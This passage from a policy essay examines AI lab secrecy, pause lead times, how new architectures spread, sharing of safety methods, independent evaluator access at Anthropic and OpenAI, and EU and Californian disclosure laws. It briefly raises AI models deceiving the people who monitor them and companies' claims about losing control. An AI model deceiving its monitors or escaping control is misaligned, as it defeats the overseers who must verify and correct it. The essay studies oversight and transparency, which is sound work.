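At a lab's normal level of effort, S grows by about 0.086 a month. If the lab spends four times as much compute on safety, S grows 1.5 times as fast. The table applies these figures to leads of different lengths, assuming the lab stops improving its model and does safety research for the whole period.

| Length of the lead | Danger left, normal effort | Danger left, four times the compute |
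|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 68% |
| 6 months | 60% | 46% |
| 12 months | 36% | 21% |

On these assumptions, three months would help, but most of the danger would remain. The table isn't evidence that pauses work, because Gan chose the rate of 0.086 so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe in a scenario from 75% to about 40%. Both percentages are a forecasting group's judgments. If safety researchers don't know how to control a model at all, S might hardly grow however long they have.

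In Gan's model, a pause removes the danger of training stronger systems. The danger of running the existing system remains, and falls only as researchers learn more. This is consistent with Anthropic's remark about internal models.

### Would a new design stay secret for longer?

Most of the evidence comes from improvements to large transformers trained on text. A different kind of AI might be easier or harder to keep secret, depending on how many people are looking for it and what they need besides the idea to build it.

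Suppose n teams are looking for the same method and each has a probability p of finding it in any month. The average wait until one of them succeeds is about:

wait = 1 / (n × p)

If p were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 25 teams would take two months on average and two teams would take 25 months. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was probably closer to the 25-team case, since several labs seem to have been working on it before o1, while a design unlike the transformer might be closer to the two-team case. But once the inventor of such a design shows a working product, more teams start looking, and each has a better idea of where to look. Keeping the discovery itself secret would probably protect it for much longer than announcing it and withholding the details.

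Ideas also differ in what else a rival needs in order to use them. Cottier found that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and the gains from scaling so predictable. Smaller groups could read about that insight but couldn't get enough chips or experienced staff.

| Kind of advance | How a rival could get it | What slows the rival down | Case |
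|---|---|---|---|
| Simple training recipe | Guess it from the results | Lack of a strong base model | o1-preview to R1, 130 days |
| New architecture | Rediscover it, or hire someone who knows it | Few people may be looking | Google published the transformer |
| Much larger scale | Learn that it is worth the money | Chips and cost | GPT-3 to OPT-175B, 23 months |
| Large-scale engineering | Hire a team, or learn from failures | Experience | Keeping thousands of chips running |

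A new architecture could be especially hard to keep secret if it worked at small scale. Google trained its larger 2017 transformer on eight chips in three and a half days, so one departing researcher could have taken everything a rival needed. It is much harder for one person to take what a lab has learned from years of work on a cluster of 16,000 chips.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in "Foom and Doom" (2025) that the most dangerous systems will come from a new paradigm. He expects it to learn more like a brain does, and thinks it would need far less compute than today's leading models. Developers might also need little further research to turn a version that looks unimpressive into one far beyond human ability.

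If he is right, secrecy would matter more than it has for language models. The cost of chips held back most groups that tried to follow GPT-3, but it would not stop people from using a published recipe for such a system. Yet the inventor might benefit little from its lead. It could publish the idea before realising how powerful it was, or realise this only shortly before a dangerous model existed. People would have to do most of the safety work earlier, by studying systems that didn't exist yet.

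Byrnes's forecast depends on today's approach falling short, which many researchers at the frontier labs doubt. Their case has grown stronger since he wrote. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, made with an unreleased version of Claude. This weakens the case for treating current models as unimportant, though it doesn't rule out a better paradigm.

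### Safety methods that don't spread

Even if a leading lab uses its time well, the next lab to reach the same level needs safety methods too. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues that companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. Legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share details privately, and an attempt at a private sharing programme proved very difficult. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they read rivals' papers and system cards to learn how to train or monitor a model, but these documents usually lack the practical detail they need to try a method on their own systems.

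The lead-time argument has a serious problem if labs also withhold their safety methods. Suppose a lab spends four months learning how to monitor a new kind of model and publishes only a summary. A rival that builds the same kind of model four months later then has to repeat the work or do without it. Bostrom's exception for safety measures would only partly solve this, because labs can't fully separate safety from capabilities. Instructions for monitoring a model, for example, may reveal how the lab trained it.

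Cotra also wants more evidence to reach scientists outside the industry. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but would gain less than company staff from moving fast, so they might weigh speed and safety differently. She says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove.

Secrecy also makes defence harder. Software companies, hospitals and governments can't prepare for an attack they don't know a model can carry out. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it at least warned them what was coming. Describing the model's abilities was enough for that, and publishing its number of layers would not have helped. Researchers who want to know why a model fails need more, including facts about its training data and access to its internal workings.

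### What evaluators may publish

Companies could let outside evaluators see the evidence and report on it. METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude fell short of this. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post written from METR's point of view, the tests were done under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and it didn't have enough access for a proper evaluation.

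In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two anonymous people who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether lab employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two labs at once.

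Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve new firms' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

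Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic said it couldn't make everything public because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

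The three sets of terms had different results:

| METR's work | Company's power over the text | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Non-disclosure agreement | No right to disclose its findings |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it | Full review, because Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | No veto, but Anthropic could redact non-public information | Main conclusions, without most of the best evidence |

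The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers had fewer secrets to reveal. Evaluators saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying the confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

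METR said much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see it have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. The chair of the British committee asked why Anthropic had redacted the assessment, and White refused to give the committee the full version or the missing information. She accepted that withholding this material made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

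An evaluator with deep access can still correct a company's public account. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

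### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union and California now require some disclosure from AI companies, but only part of it is public.

| Law | What the company must provide | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model documentation | Architecture, parameters, training method, data, compute, training time and energy use | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, data summary | Outline of the training content | Everyone |
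| California's SB 53, published documents | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Everyone, with redactions |
| California's SB 53, reports to the state | Serious safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system | Everyone |

The model documentation that the EU requires covers most of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. Companies must keep it up to date but don't have to publish it, and officials who receive it must protect trade secrets. Developers that release a model's weights under an open licence are exempt unless the model counts as a systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The public gets only the data summary, such as OpenAI's seven-page form for GPT-6 Astra.

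SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how much they used outside evaluators. The law doesn't require them to publish a model's architecture or parameter count. They can redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

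The law's rule on internal use is the most relevant to the models in the Axios article. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California officials may therefore know something about unreleased models that the public doesn't. But outsiders can't easily check which models pass the compute thresholds in either law, because most frontier labs withhold their models' compute figures.

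AB 2013 requires companies to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal information. They can comply with general ranges and a high-level summary, without publishing anything like the GPT-3 paper's table of sources. The blog post *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic's disclosure obviously fails to meet "the spirit of the law", although its writer sympathizes somewhat with the industry's views on copyright.

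### Can regulators replace readers?

Confidential disclosure could replace open papers for some purposes. An official with the EU documentation could check a company's claim that a model was small or had used little compute, and rivals would learn nothing unless the documents leaked. Regulators also have more power than a paper's readers to act on what they learn.

For this to work, regulators need a legal right to the information and staff who understand it. Voluntary arrangements are less dependable. In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. In December, White wrote that Anthropic valued its work with the institute, but in the same letter she refused to give Parliament the full METR assessment.

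However, a regulator can't do everything that scientists do with a published paper. A few officials won't repeat as many experiments as hundreds of research groups, and they can't pass a useful safety method on to another lab if the company calls it a trade secret. The required documents may also omit the most important evidence, since a parameter count, for example, is little help in predicting whether a model will deceive the people who monitor it.

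Labs could reduce the conflict by giving regulators the details at once and publishing them later. Open-weight developers took a little over eight months to pass GPT-5, so a report published a year after GPT-5's release would have given leading rivals little help. Outside researchers could still have used it to study how the model worked and why it failed. OpenAI and DeepMind did something similar when they delayed the GPT-3 and Gopher papers. But neither the EU law nor the Californian ones require a company to publish its methods once they are out of date.
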